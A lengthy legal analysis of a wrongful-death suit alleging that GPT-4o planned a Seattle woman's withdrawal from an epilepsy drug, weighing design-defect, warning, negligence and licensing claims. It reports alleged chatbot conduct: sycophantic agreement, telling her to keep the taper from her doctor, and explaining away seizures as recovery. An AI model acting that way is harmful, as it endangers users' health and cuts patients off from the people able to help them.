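Published accounts of the Wan complaint describe only some of its criticisms of the design. EconoTimes reports the allegation that OpenAI put engagement and user growth ahead of safeguards, and the family's lawyer has criticized the model's warmth. PPC Land gives a more detailed list of five features from the complaint in a similar suit, Nelson: memory that persists between conversations, a human-like manner, a tendency to flatter and agree, a short context window (the recent conversation the model can draw on), and techniques that prolong conversations. Wan's parents may not have pleaded all five.

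**Memory.** The Nelson complaint alleges that GPT-4o stored the fact that Nelson had a severe substance use disorder and used it to tailor drug advice to him. If GPT-4o stored Wan's epilepsy and her dose in the same way, her parents could argue that OpenAI had the information it needed to trigger extra caution and used it only to personalize her replies. They probably shouldn't argue that memory itself was the defect, because a chatbot that forgot her epilepsy would have been more dangerous, and people with chronic illnesses benefit from not having to explain them every time.

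The context window might matter more. The Nelson lawyers argue that old warnings drop out of it, so the model replies based on a conversation in which the risky behavior already seems normal. Wan was sending more than 1,500 messages a week in 2025, so an early warning about lamotrigine could have dropped out within days while her goal of reaching zero stayed in memory. Her lawyers could check this against the log and OpenAI's technical records. OpenAI would reply that every model has a limited window and that longer ones cost more to run. Both points are relevant under the risk-benefit test.

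Tech Justice Law's *Complaint* for Michael Lines, who survived a suicide attempt, alleges that updates in November 2024 and January 2025 made GPT-4o better at mirroring a user's mood. It also objects to the questions at the end of GPT-4o's replies, which invited him to continue. Wan told ChatGPT that she was coming to see it as a friend, so her parents could make the same argument. But many users wanted GPT-4o's warmth. When OpenAI replaced the model with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people protested that the company restored it for paying subscribers within days. OpenAI can cite this as evidence of a benefit, while the parents can cite it as evidence of dependence and point out that OpenAI by then had a newer model to offer.

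**Agreement with the user.** In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o and acknowledged that the model had become "overly supportive but disingenuous", a phrase that the Lines lawyers quote. *When helpfulness backfires* (Chen et al., 2025) tested five language models by asking them to write messages telling patients to avoid one drug and take another, although the two were the same drug under different names. The GPT models, including GPT-4o, complied every time. When told that it could refuse and reminded to recall the facts first, GPT-4o rejected 94 percent of the requests. That a short instruction made such a difference, at least in a simple task with a checkable answer, makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that a safer design was out of reach.

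It is less clear that agreeableness explains what happened to Wan. When she asked about going back on the drug, a model that simply went along with her doubts would have encouraged her to do so, but ChatGPT held her to the plan. It may have been agreeing with the goal she had set weeks earlier, giving an anxious person the comfort she seemed to want, or simply wrong about withdrawal symptoms. Experts could try to distinguish between these explanations by running her messages through GPT-4o again, changing one feature at a time. According to LegalReader, the Nelson family wants a court to order the permanent destruction of GPT-4o. If that happened before the Wan trial, Wan's parents could not run this test.

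### The Model Spec as a safer design

The parents' most concrete criticism concerns the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. Colliander reports that they contrast its firm barrier against reproducing copyrighted text with its restriction on medical advice, which was only a default that a user could negotiate away. This contrast is more useful in court than the Raine family's comparison with copyright because it relies on a text that OpenAI wrote and dated.

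The version in force in January and February 2026 dated from December 18, 2025. OpenAI ranked its instructions in it by authority. Nobody using the model could change the root-level rules. Below those were instructions that developers (businesses building on OpenAI's models) could change, followed by ones that users could change. For medical, legal and financial questions, OpenAI wanted its models to provide information without giving regulated advice, and to encourage users to see a professional where appropriate.

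Much depends on the level OpenAI assigned to the passage on regulated advice. If ordinary users could override it, the family's description is accurate, and they can argue that OpenAI knowingly let patients switch off a medical safeguard. If only developers could override it, the description is wrong, but the facts might be even worse for OpenAI. Wan was using ChatGPT directly, with no outside developer involved, so the restriction should have applied whatever she asked for, and GPT-4o would have broken OpenAI's own rule by writing her a personal dosing schedule.

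The parents should also expect OpenAI to exploit a weakness in the comparison with copyright. A rule on medical advice can be worded as firmly as a rule on copyright, but it is much harder to apply. A company can detect copied text by matching it against the original, while telling medical information from medical advice takes judgment. The same sentence about reducing a dose could be harmless background for a nursing student and dangerous for a patient who has the tablets in front of her.

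#### How much would a refusal cost?

Refusing to discuss medicines at all would hurt many people, including those who can't easily see a doctor and those who want to understand a prescription they already have or decide whether a symptom is urgent. OpenAI can cite this harm against the parents' proposal under the last *Barker* factor.

Instead of a flat refusal, the parents could propose that ChatGPT explain what lamotrigine does and why people taper it, but decline to write a schedule for stopping it unless a doctor is involved. Or they could propose only that ChatGPT never help a patient hide a drug change from the doctor treating her. It is hard to think of anyone who would lose useful medical information under that rule, and it would bar the alleged advice that took away the daughter's best chance of getting help.

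The Nelson family has asked for harsher measures, including hard-coded refusals on illicit drugs and automatic termination of a conversation during a medical crisis. Ending the conversation seems unwise, because a chatbot that stops responding when somebody reports trouble breathing could make things worse. Telling the person to call an ambulance and staying available would be better.

#### Would a rule have changed anything?

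OpenAI can also argue that a written rule doesn't guarantee a model's behavior. The company acknowledged in the Model Spec that its released models didn't yet fully follow it. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, and rewriting a sentence in December 2025 would not have helped Wan without more training or a separate check on the model's replies.

So the parents should treat the rule as a description of the design they want and point to two existing mechanisms that could have enforced it. The Nelson complaint includes a screenshot from April 2024, before the launch of GPT-4o, in which ChatGPT refused to answer Nelson's questions about recreational drugs. In September 2025, OpenAI began moving some conversations from GPT-4o to a more careful model when its systems detected signs of acute distress. OpenAI could have extended this switching to seizure symptoms, although getting it right would have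 needed medical work.

PPC Land describes a California law, in effect since January 1, 2026, that bars a company that developed or used an AI system from defending itself by claiming that the system caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI therefore can't argue that GPT-4o, rather than the company, was responsible for the replies, though it may still argue that no available design would have prevented them.

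On October 29, 2026, two days after the parents sued, OpenAI published a reorganized Model Spec and explained it in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The revised spec groups its guidance under five values, including harm minimization, and makes faithfulness to human intent the foundation. It keeps firm boundaries, but OpenAI wants more capable models to use judgment where instructions don't cover a situation. Relying on the model's judgment is close to the opposite of what the parents are asking for. The approach could be sensible for a model with good judgment, but the revision isn't evidence that GPT-4o had good judgment. It also came more than eight months after Wan's death, so the December 2025 text is the relevant version for her case.

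### Evidence on chatbot health advice

To weigh risks against benefits, jurors would need to know how often chatbots help with health questions and how often they mislead. EMARKETER's *New ChatGPT medical advice lawsuit tests limits of AI health disclaimers* cites OpenAI data showing that about a quarter of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users ask a health question each week, and 5 percent, or 40 million people, ask one every day. If one in 100,000 of those daily users acted on a dangerous answer, that would be 400 people a day, but ChatGPT could still have helped far more.

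Some of the best evidence of benefit comes from *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025), a study of 39,849 patient visits at 15 Nairobi clinics run by Penda Health, which worked with OpenAI on the research. Some clinicians had a tool that reviewed their notes and flagged possible mistakes. It was based on GPT-4o, the model that allegedly misled Wan, but its users could recognize a bad suggestion. Independent physicians who rated a sample of the visits found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors among the clinicians who had the tool.

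*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026) reports a randomized study of 1,298 people in Britain. Bean and colleagues gave them written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and where to seek care. Participants used GPT-4o, one of two other models, or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. The models alone identified a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5 percent, no better than the control group. Many left out important details or missed the right suggestion in the reply.

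That result partly supports both sides. OpenAI can argue that users share responsibility for what they tell the model. But the company sells ChatGPT to ordinary users, and the *Barker* test covers foreseeable use, including clumsy use. Wan also differed from the typical participant in that she knew her illness well and told the model about it at length.

In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (Draelos et al., 2025), physicians evaluated four chatbots' replies to each of 222 questions of the kind patients ask. They judged about 13 percent of GPT-4o's replies unsafe, compared with 5 percent for the best of the four. That gap between products on sale at the same time suggests that a safer design was feasible. But the researchers selected the questions, so 13 percent isn't the rate of unsafe replies in everyday use.

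OpenAI's own test supports the argument that newer models are better. For *HealthBench* (2025), Arora and colleagues at OpenAI had 262 physicians write scoring criteria for 5,000 health conversations. GPT-4o scored 32 percent and o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025, scored 60 percent. These scores are awkward for OpenAI in this lawsuit because they indicate that it had a considerably better model for health questions nine months before Wan began her taper, and kept offering GPT-4o to subscribers. OpenAI could reply that subscribers who picked GPT-4o had alternatives, and that o3 was slower.

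Newer products still make serious mistakes. The Nelson complaint cites a stress test in which researchers used 60 clinician-written cases from 21 areas of medicine to produce 960 responses. According to PPC Land's report on the complaint, the system missed the urgency in more than half of the high-risk emergencies. These emergencies were only part of the test, and written cases can't show how real patients would have acted.

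None of these studies reproduced Wan's situation, in which one person talked to a chatbot about the same drug for weeks and kept asking whether she was safe. Most tested single questions or short exchanges. If long conversations make models less reliable, as the Nelson lawyers argue, the studies underestimate the danger to someone like her. The chat log could be better evidence on that point than any of the published research.

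### What OpenAI told users

For the failure-to-warn claim, the parents would have to prove that GPT-4o carried a risk that OpenAI knew of, or could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, and that ordinary users wouldn't have recognized it. They would also have to prove that OpenAI's warnings were inadequate and that a proper warning would probably have made a difference. They wouldn't have to prove that a better design was possible.

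OpenAI will probably argue that the danger was obvious. Manufacturers don't have to warn users about risks the users already know, and Wan had lived with epilepsy since she was 14. The parents would have a stronger argument if they defined the risk as one particular to ChatGPT, that it can confidently explain away dangerous symptoms. Even patients who know that stopping a seizure drug is risky may not know that a chatbot they have consulted about their illness for months can be badly wrong about whether they are having seizures. OpenAI knew at least part of this by April 2025, when it withdrew the overly supportive update.

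Tech Justice Law's *Amended Complaint* (2025) for Allan Brooks, a Canadian user, alleges that consumers did not receive "a single warning". This is an overstatement if it refers to ChatGPT's mistakes in general. Under the chat box, OpenAI reminded users that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that they should check important information. In its terms of use, it told them not to treat the output as a substitute for professional advice. Its usage policies, as revised on October 29, 2025, prohibited tailored advice that requires a license, such as medical advice, unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved.

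OpenAI can cite these texts in its defense, but they are poor warnings for someone in Wan's position. The line under the chat box was the same whether a user asked about a cake recipe or an anti-seizure drug. Few people read terms of use. The usage policy listed what customers mustn't do with the service but didn't describe any danger. If the parents are right, the product itself supplied exactly the tailored advice that the policy prohibited. OpenAI might argue that Wan broke its rules by asking for the schedule. In California, though, a manufacturer must allow for misuse that it can reasonably foresee, and with 40 million people a day asking about their health, OpenAI could easily foresee this.

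Warnings inside the replies would have been more noticeable, but they had become rare. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) tested language models on 500 medical questions and found that the share of answers with a medical disclaimer fell from 26.3 percent for models from 2022 to under 1 percent for those from 2025. The decline doesn't prove carelessness, since users may well ignore a disclaimer that appears on every answer. A warning reserved for dangerous requests would probably work better.

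#### When the product contradicts the warning

The parents' strongest argument is that ChatGPT undid whatever warnings OpenAI gave. A California precedent on drug marketing, *Stevens v. Parke, Davis & Co.* (1973), supports them. In that case, a patient died after taking the antibiotic Chloromycetin, which could cause a fatal blood disorder. The manufacturer had printed a warning, but the California Supreme Court upheld the company's liability because jurors could find that its vigorous promotion of the drug had led doctors to disregard the danger.

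Parke, Davis weakened its warning through advertisements and salesmen. ChatGPT allegedly weakened its warning in private conversation with the person at risk, each time she raised a concern. Someone who reads that she has absolutely no reason to worry about her symptoms is unlikely to give a general notice at the bottom of the screen more weight than that reassurance.

The Nelson case has a similar contradiction. Matthew Bergman, one of the family's lawyers, said in a Tech Justice Law press release that ChatGPT recommended a dangerous drug combination without the most basic warning. According to PPC Land's account of the complaint, however, ChatGPT had stated earlier in the same conversation that mixing certain sedatives is "how people stop breathing", and it later suggested Xanax for nausea anyway. OpenAI may argue that ChatGPT did warn Nelson, and his parents can respond that the later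 advice canceled the warning.

OpenAI can point to similar replies in Wan's log, where ChatGPT occasionally told her to talk to her doctors. The order and timing of those replies will matter. A recommendation in the first week of the taper to see a doctor would help OpenAI little if ChatGPT later advised her not to tell the doctor she saw on January 29 about the taper.

OpenAI's marketing might also be relevant. The company introduced ChatGPT Health in January 2026, the month Wan's taper began, and described it as supporting, not replacing, medical care. Her parents could argue that promoting ChatGPT for health questions encouraged people to trust it, but they would need evidence that she saw the promotion. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches Health in ChatGPT a day after lawsuit seeks to block it* (2026) covers the wider release in July, which came too late to have influenced her.

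OpenAI can argue that she would have ignored even an excellent on-screen warning, citing the antidepressant episode and her father's plea on the phone. The parents can reply that she trusted ChatGPT more than she trusted her doctors, so a warning from ChatGPT itself was the one most likely to stop her.

### The removal of GPT-4o as evidence

OpenAI removed GPT-4o about a day after Wan died. Section 1151 of California's Evidence Code limits the plaintiffs' ability to present the removal to jurors as an admission that the model was dangerous. If a defendant takes a precaution after an accident, the plaintiff can't use it to prove negligence or other culpable conduct. The rule exists so that people will repair hazards, such as a broken step, without fearing that the repair will be used against them in court.

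The rule doesn't apply to strict product liability. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the plaintiff blamed a crash on the aluminum gearbox in a Scout off-road vehicle. The company switched to stronger iron three years after the accident, and the California Supreme Court let the jury hear about the change. The court reasoned that strict liability doesn't depend on culpable conduct, and that a mass manufacturer won't risk many more lawsuits by leaving a defect in place just to keep evidence out of one. In *Schelbauer v. Butler Manufacturing* (1984), the court extended the exception to warnings that a manufacturer adds after an accident.

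Wan's parents can therefore offer the removal as evidence on their strict-liability claims, and the judge would tell jurors not to use it to decide negligence. But OpenAI announced the retirement on January 29, when Wan was about halfway through the taper, so it wasn't reacting to her death. The parents could argue that section 1151 doesn't cover the decision, because the section concerns measures that follow an event. If the judge agreed, jurors could consider the decision on the negligence claims as well.

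The same dates make the removal less persuasive as evidence. OpenAI explained at the time that only about 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day, and companies often retire old products for commercial reasons. Replacing aluminum with iron fixed an identifiable weakness in the Scout, but withdrawing a whole model doesn't show which part of it, if any, OpenAI considered unsafe. The parents would need internal documents that connect the retirement to safety.

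OpenAI's public statements may help the parents more. In response to both the Wan and Nelson suits, the company said that the version involved was no longer available and that newer ones were better or had stronger protections. A plaintiff can generally use a defendant's own statements against it, and these suggest that a safer design was possible. The parents would still have to show that it was possible by January 2026, and the better results of OpenAI's 2025 models are stronger evidence of that.

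If the court decides that ChatGPT isn't a product, the parents lose the *Ault* exception along with strict liability. They could still bring up the removal for a limited purpose, such as contradicting an OpenAI witness who testified that the company had no safer alternative to GPT-4o.

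## Negligence and practicing medicine without a license

Negligence is the claim that doesn't depend on whether ChatGPT is a product. It has four elements: duty, breach, causation and damage. Bowen Wan's death is the damage, and whether the taper caused it is mainly a medical question. The legal dispute will be about duty and breach. The parents' argument for breach is unusual. According to WPXI, they allege that ChatGPT's suggestions were an unlawful practice of medicine.

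### Did OpenAI owe Wan a duty?

California law presumes that OpenAI owed a duty of care. Section 1714 of the Civil Code, which dates from 1872, makes everyone, including companies, responsible for injuries they cause through "want of ordinary care or skill". A defendant who wants an exemption has to persuade the judge that there is a good reason for one.

The test for an exemption comes from *Rowland v. Christian* (1968). James Rowland was a guest in Nancy Christian's apartment when a cracked faucet handle broke and cut tendons and a nerve in his hand. Christian knew about the crack and hadn't mentioned it. Older rules gave social guests little protection, but the California Supreme Court applied the general duty of care instead. It also listed what judges should consider before making an exception:

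- how foreseeable the harm was
- how certain it is that the plaintiff suffered harm
- how closely the defendant's conduct is connected with the harm
- how much moral blame the conduct deserves
- whether liability would help prevent future harm
- how heavily a duty would burden the defendant and the community
- whether insurance against the risk is available, common and affordable

Foreseeability favors Wan's parents. OpenAI's own published figures show that millions of people ask ChatGPT about their health every day. Dataconomy (2026) reports that Meetali Jain of Tech Justice Law, who represents Samuel Nelson's parents in their overdose suit, argues that OpenAI released ChatGPT knowing that people used it as a "de facto medical triage system". OpenAI's conduct is also fairly closely connected to the harm if ChatGPT wrote the schedule that Wan followed, although she had to decide each day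 to follow it.

OpenAI's best argument against a duty of care is that it would burden the community, because fear of lawsuits could lead companies to withhold useful health answers. But a duty of reasonable care doesn't require perfect answers, and jurors could find that OpenAI had a duty and still decide that it was careful enough.

*Cabral v. Ralphs Grocery Co.* (2011) makes an exemption harder to get. A Ralphs truck driver had stopped beside a freeway for a snack when Adelelmo Cabral's pickup veered off the road and hit the trailer, killing Cabral. The jury put 90 percent of the blame on Cabral, but the California Supreme Court still held that Ralphs owed him a duty, because judges should only grant exemptions for whole categories of conduct. OpenAI would therefore need to argue that companies whose chatbots give people personal instructions about prescription drugs should have no duty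 to be careful, which few judges would accept. *Cabral* also means that the duty would remain even if Wan was largely to blame.

OpenAI could instead argue that Wan endangered herself and the company merely failed to stop her, since California law generally doesn't require anyone to rescue a stranger. That defense would be reasonable if she had written her own schedule and mentioned it to ChatGPT in passing, but it is weaker if ChatGPT drew up the schedule, as the family alleges.

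### Judging the company's conduct

The negligence and strict liability claims raise different questions about the same message, such as the alleged advice to keep her dose at zero after she asked about restarting the drug. For strict liability, jurors would consider whether a defect in GPT-4o's design produced that advice, and OpenAI's efforts to prevent it would be no defense. For negligence, they would consider what people at OpenAI knew and did about such replies.

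That makes the negligence claim depend more on internal records. They could show whether OpenAI tested GPT-4o on patients who wanted to stop a drug or only on single questions, and whether it checked if the advice got worse over weeks of conversation. A bad answer doesn't prove carelessness, because a careful company can release a model that sometimes makes mistakes. But if OpenAI's staff had found that GPT-4o talked patients out of seeing their doctors and the company kept selling it unchanged, jurors would have good reason to find OpenAI negligent.

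The parents also have the burden of proving negligence throughout the case. One reason to argue that ChatGPT practiced medicine is that a licensing law could partly relieve them of this burden. The other is that the argument might change the standard by which jurors judge OpenAI.

### Software maker or clinician?

In the suit by Michael Lines, who survived a suicide attempt, Tech Justice Law and its co-counsel measure OpenAI against "a reasonably prudent technology company". Jurors applying that standard would look at how such a company tests, monitors and corrects a product. OpenAI would probably show that its competitors' chatbots also answered questions about drugs. Industry custom is relevant but doesn't decide whether a company was negligent. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for lacking radios that would have warned them of a storm, although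 few tug owners had them. The court reasoned that a whole industry may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

A doctor has to meet a different standard, the skill and care that reasonably careful doctors would use in similar circumstances. Expert witnesses normally explain that standard to the jury. Courts have also applied it to people who treat patients without a license, since otherwise the law would require less care from an unqualified person than from a qualified one. The parents can argue that ChatGPT took on a neurologist's task, so OpenAI should be held to a neurologist's standard.

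Holding ChatGPT to a specialist's standard would help the family considerably. They could ask a neurologist whether the advice was acceptable, without having to examine how OpenAI ran its tests. OpenAI can reply that it never agreed to be Wan's doctor, that it told users not to treat ChatGPT as one, and that she had real doctors. It can add that applying a specialist's standard to a general-purpose chatbot in every field would make OpenAI liable as a neurologist, a tax lawyer and a structural engineer.

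A judge may well apply the standard of care for a technology company and still let neurologists testify. A company that knows patients use its product needs to find out what advice is safe, and medical experts can explain what it would have learned by asking. The parents would then have to prove both that the advice was bad and that reasonable precautions would have prevented it.

Even if OpenAI were held to a doctor's standard of care, California's cap on malpractice damages would not protect it. The cap limits what families can recover for loss of companionship and similar harm, and it applies only when the defendant is a licensed health care provider.

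### What was wrong with the advice

Nicholas Poolos, Wan's epilepsy specialist, made the clearest medical criticism when he said that taking her off lamotrigine would have been malpractice. He knew her history, and his opinion is close to what the parents need from an expert. But he was talking about his own duties as her neurologist, and a comment to a newspaper isn't testimony. He may also have an interest in the outcome, because OpenAI could argue that her doctors missed signs of the taper. An independent epilepsy specialist would make a better witness.

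The Food and Drug Administration's label supports the opposite conclusion, at least on speed. It calls for halving the dose each week over at least two weeks. EconoTimes reports that the label also allows a faster withdrawal if there is a safety concern. One such concern is the dangerous rash that lamotrigine can cause.

At the label's pace, a patient on 400 milligrams a day would be down to about 200 after one week and 100 or less after two. An even reduction over 25 days would leave her on about 290 after one week and 175 after two. Unless its reductions were very uneven, the original plan was therefore more gradual than the label's minimum, which favors OpenAI.

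So the parents need to be precise about where the fault lies. They have four main candidates.

**Ending a drug that worked.** Poolos addressed whether to stop the drug and the label covers how, so the two are compatible. But competent adults may refuse medicine, and Wan had a reason: she believed the drug was affecting her speech before important job interviews. In *Truman v. Thomas* (1980), a woman died of cervical cancer after her doctor failed to tell her the danger of refusing a Pap smear. The California Supreme Court held that doctors must explain the risks of declining a recommended test. By a similar standard, ChatGPT should at least have told Wan clearly, before she started coming off the drug, that uncontrolled seizures can kill. A good doctor who couldn't change her mind would also have discussed a lower dose or a replacement drug.

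The parents allege that ChatGPT later sped up the dose reductions, which could weaken OpenAI's reliance on the label. Based on the published dates, the whole taper still appears to have lasted more than two weeks, since it began on January 16 and Wan told her father in early February that she was splitting tablets. But the last few reductions could have been steeper than half a dose in a week, and only a daily dose record would show whether they were.

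The complaint alleges that ChatGPT encouraged Wan not to tell her primary care doctor what she was doing (Cara, 2026, *Seattle Woman Died After Following ChatGPT's Medical Advice*). This allegation doesn't depend on the right pace for a taper. Under either standard of care, jurors could easily understand why the advice was dangerous, since a primary care doctor who wasn't an epilepsy specialist could still have called one.

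According to WPXI, the suit alleges that ChatGPT described Wan's seizures and other symptoms as part of recovery. Even a taper that begins at a reasonable pace needs to stop or slow down when the patient gets worse. A human doctor would have examined her, measured the drug in her blood or sent her to a hospital. ChatGPT couldn't do any of these things, which was a good reason to tell her to see a doctor.

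The advice on secrecy and the reassurances about symptoms are the parents' best evidence of negligence. The parents can use both to argue that the patient was getting worse while the people who could help her didn't know why. If they focus instead on the 25-day length of ChatGPT's plan, the jury may compare it with the drug's label, which allowed a faster schedule.

### Section 2052

Law360's and Realtid's accounts of the complaint show that the parents are using licensing rules to support a negligence claim, but neither account names the statutes. The obvious candidate is section 2052 of California's Business and Professions Code.

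Section 2052 makes it a crime to practice, attempt to practice, or advertise oneself as practicing "any system or mode of treating the sick or afflicted in this state" without the right license. It also covers any unlicensed person who "diagnoses, treats, operates for, or prescribes for" another person's disease, injury or other physical or mental condition. The penalty can be a fine of up to $10,000, imprisonment or both.

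Prosecutors bring the criminal cases. The Medical Board of California, which licenses doctors, can ask a court to stop unlicensed practice, and so can any group of ten or more licensed physicians. Section 2052 doesn't give an injured patient a right to sue, but it leaves other legal remedies in place.

#### Can software practice medicine?

In a case about legal advice, OpenAI argued that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and can't practice law. A similar argument would be weak here if it meant only that ChatGPT has no medical license, because lacking a license is part of the offense. A stronger argument is that section 2052 applies to persons, that ChatGPT isn't one, and that nobody at OpenAI diagnosed Wan or knew she existed.

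The parents can answer that they are suing OpenAI and that a company can practice medicine through whatever it uses to treat people. In *People v. Pacific Health Corp.* (1938), the California Supreme Court held that a corporation practiced medicine unlawfully by selling the services of doctors it paid. The case involved human doctors, so it doesn't settle whether a company can also practice medicine through software.

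*In re Reynoso* (2007) is a closer precedent. A man filing for bankruptcy paid to use a website whose software took his answers, determined where they belonged on the court forms, and selected which of his possessions to claim as exempt from creditors. The Ninth Circuit held that the site's operators had practiced law without a license under California law because the software gave him personal legal advice, even though the process was automatic. Wan's lawyers could make a similar argument about a schedule listing her doses and dates. OpenAI could respond that the bankruptcy site advertised legal expertise and did only one job, while ChatGPT was a general-purpose product, and that OpenAI told users in its terms not to rely on it in place of a professional.

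It is hard to say where giving medical information ends and practicing medicine begins. Explaining on a website how doctors taper lamotrigine isn't practicing medicine. If every answer that takes account of someone's symptoms counts as practice, OpenAI commits an enormous number of crimes each day, and a judge will hesitate to read a criminal statute that way. The parents can offer a narrower reading that covers only a sustained course of treatment for one person. ChatGPT allegedly set Wan's doses, interpreted her symptoms and adjusted the plan over more than three weeks, which looks far more like treatment than one answer about a headache does.

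California also exempts unlicensed healers, such as herbalists, in sections 2053.5 and 2053.6 of the same code. Healers lose the exemption if they recommend stopping a drug that a licensed practitioner prescribed, or if they willfully diagnose and treat someone in a way that risks serious harm. They must also disclose that they aren't licensed physicians. Tech Justice Law cites these limits in the Lines complaint, but the sentence is garbled and, read literally, denies that OpenAI recommended stopping any drugs. The limits fit Wan's case much better than the Lines case. Wan was taking a prescription drug, and her parents' main allegation is that ChatGPT planned her withdrawal from it. The exemption's limits show that California considered advice to stop a prescribed drug too dangerous to leave to unlicensed people.

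OpenAI could also argue that the First Amendment protects ChatGPT's advice because it consists only of words. In *Hines v. Pardo* (2024), a federal appeals court held that Texas couldn't stop a retired veterinarian from giving individual pet owners advice online about animals he hadn't examined. The decision doesn't bind California courts, and a state has stronger reasons to protect patients than pets. But it weakens the assumption that personal advice stops counting as speech when it's the kind a professional normally gives.

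#### A patient in Seattle

Location could be a more practical problem, because section 2052 refers to treating people "in this state" and Wan was in Washington. In *Hageseth v. Superior Court* (2007), which involved the reverse situation, a Colorado doctor had approved an online order for an antidepressant from a student in California, who later killed himself. The California Court of Appeal let prosecutors charge the doctor under section 2052 although he was not in California at the time. Doctors who treat patients remotely generally need a license where the patient is, so OpenAI could argue that anything resembling treatment took place in Seattle.

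The parents could reply that OpenAI designed and ran the service from San Francisco, and that the words "in this state" don't clearly limit the part of the statute on diagnosing and prescribing. Washington also has its own licensing law, whose definition of practicing medicine fits a chatbot better than California's because it includes offering to "advise" someone about a disease. But if the judge applied Washington law to the whole negligence claim, the parents would also lose California's presumption of negligence, because breaking most statutes in Washington is only evidence of negligence.

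#### The psychology claim

Psychologists need a separate license in California. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* describes a suit that makes a licensing argument about advice on treatment for mental health struggles. Wan's parents may be thinking of the many times ChatGPT soothed her worries about the taper. Those exchanges are important evidence, but comforting an anxious person isn't necessarily psychological treatment, since friends often do it. The medical claim seems much stronger because it rests on a schedule of doses.

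### AB 489

AB 489, a California law on AI and medical licenses, took effect on January 1, 2026, fifteen days before Wan's taper plan began. It added section 4999.9 to the Business and Professions Code. California already prohibited unlicensed people from using titles and phrases that suggest they have a health care license, such as "physician." AB 489 lets the authorities enforce those rules against anyone who develops or deploys an AI system that uses such terms in its advertising or functionality.

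The law also prohibits wording that implies that the AI system's advice comes from "a natural person in possession of the appropriate license". The boards that license each profession enforce the law, which doesn't create a right for injured users to sue.

Wan's parents have an advantage over Lines on timing. Lines attempted suicide in March 2025, nine months before AB 489 took effect, though his lawyers still cite the law. All of GPT-4o's advice to Wan came after the law took effect. OpenAI's release of the model in 2024 doesn't matter, because the law covers companies that deploy a system as well as those that develop one.

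The law's wording is a bigger obstacle. AB 489 covers AI systems that present themselves as licensed humans, and none of the published messages shows ChatGPT telling Wan that it was a doctor or that a doctor was behind its answers. She had used it for years and knew it was a chatbot. The Lines lawyers argue instead that ChatGPT implied professional expertise simply by giving advice that only a professional should give. If that were right, almost any medical answer would break the law, and the legislature would hardly have needed to address titles and phrases.

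OpenAI can also use AB 489 to attack the parents' reading of section 2052. It can argue that lawmakers would not have passed a law only about impersonation if they thought existing law already barred AI systems from giving personal medical advice. The parents can answer that lawmakers may close one gap without taking a position on the rest of the law. Both arguments are reasonable, and neither would be decisive on its own.

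### Turning a licensing law into a negligence claim

A doctrine called negligence per se lets a private plaintiff use a law that only the state enforces. In California, it comes from section 669 of the Evidence Code. If someone breaks a law meant to keep people safe, the court presumes that they were careless. For example, if a driver runs a red light and hits a pedestrian, the pedestrian doesn't have to prove that a reasonable driver would have stopped, because traffic law already requires drivers to stop.

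The presumption has four requirements. The defendant must have violated a law, and the violation must have caused the injury. The injury must also be of a kind the law was meant to prevent, and the injured person must belong to the group it was meant to protect. Jurors normally decide whether the defendant violated the law and whether the violation caused the injury, while the judge decides which injuries the law was meant to prevent and whom it was meant to protect.

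Tech Justice Law and its co-counsel go through these requirements in the Lines complaint, first for section 2052 and then for AB 489. Wan's parents could adapt most of the argument on section 2052. California restricts medical practice partly to protect patients from bad treatment by unqualified people, and their daughter was a patient who allegedly received bad treatment.

Causation is hard to prove because the lack of a license must have contributed to the harm. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), a woman became paralyzed after treatment by a chiropractor who had no license to practice medicine. The trial judge let jurors treat the missing license as evidence of negligence, but New York's highest court reversed the verdict. A license wouldn't have made the chiropractor more skillful, so the woman had to prove that he had treated her carelessly. The court agreed, however, that he had to meet the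 standard of a licensed practitioner.

The decision isn't binding in California, and New York's legislature later changed the rule, but the decision's reasoning is hard to refute. If a licensed neurologist could have recommended the same doses without being negligent, the absence of a license didn't cause Wan's death. The parents therefore still need evidence like Poolos's that a competent doctor would have acted differently. Once they have it, negligence per se may add little beyond shifting the burden of proof to OpenAI.

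OpenAI could then rebut the presumption by showing that it did what a reasonably careful company that wanted to obey the law would have done. It would probably point to its policy against tailored medical advice and its disclaimers. The parents would ask what OpenAI did to make GPT-4o follow the policy.

Negligence per se helps to prove a breach of duty but doesn't create the duty, so the parents also need the general duty under section 1714.

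### The Unfair Competition Law

The other way to use a licensing law is through California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL). Its "unlawful" branch lets a plaintiff use a business's violation of almost any other law as the basis for a claim. In *Stop Youth Addiction v. Lucky Stores* (1998), the California Supreme Court let a private company sue a supermarket chain under the UCL for selling cigarettes to minors, although the criminal law against those sales gave the company no right to sue.

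Lines's lawyers base their "unlawful" argument on the crime of encouraging suicide and mention unlicensed medicine under "unfair" practices. That crime doesn't fit Wan's case, because her parents don't claim that she meant to die. A UCL claim from them would more naturally cite section 2052 under the "unlawful" branch.

The family would face a requirement that voters added in 2004, partly to stop lawyers from suing small businesses on behalf of people who had lost nothing. A private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the unfair practice, and a death alone doesn't count. The loss can be small. In *Kwikset Corp. v. Superior Court* (2011), the court allowed a suit by people who had bought locks labeled "Made in U.S.A." that contained foreign parts, because they said they wouldn't have bought the locks without that label.

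Lines claims his monthly ChatGPT Plus fees as his loss. Wan presumably paid too, since OpenAI had limited GPT-4o to subscribers months before her taper. Her parents could argue that she paid for a service OpenAI provided unlawfully, or that she wouldn't have subscribed if she had known how unreliable its medical advice was. The second argument is uncertain because she used ChatGPT for many other things. The money was hers, so her parents would probably have to sue for it as her successors.

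Under the UCL, a private plaintiff can get back money the defendant took and can ask for an injunction, a court order to change a practice. The statute doesn't provide punitive damages or compensation for a death. For the Wan family, the refund would be trivial, and the injunction would be the main reason to use the statute.

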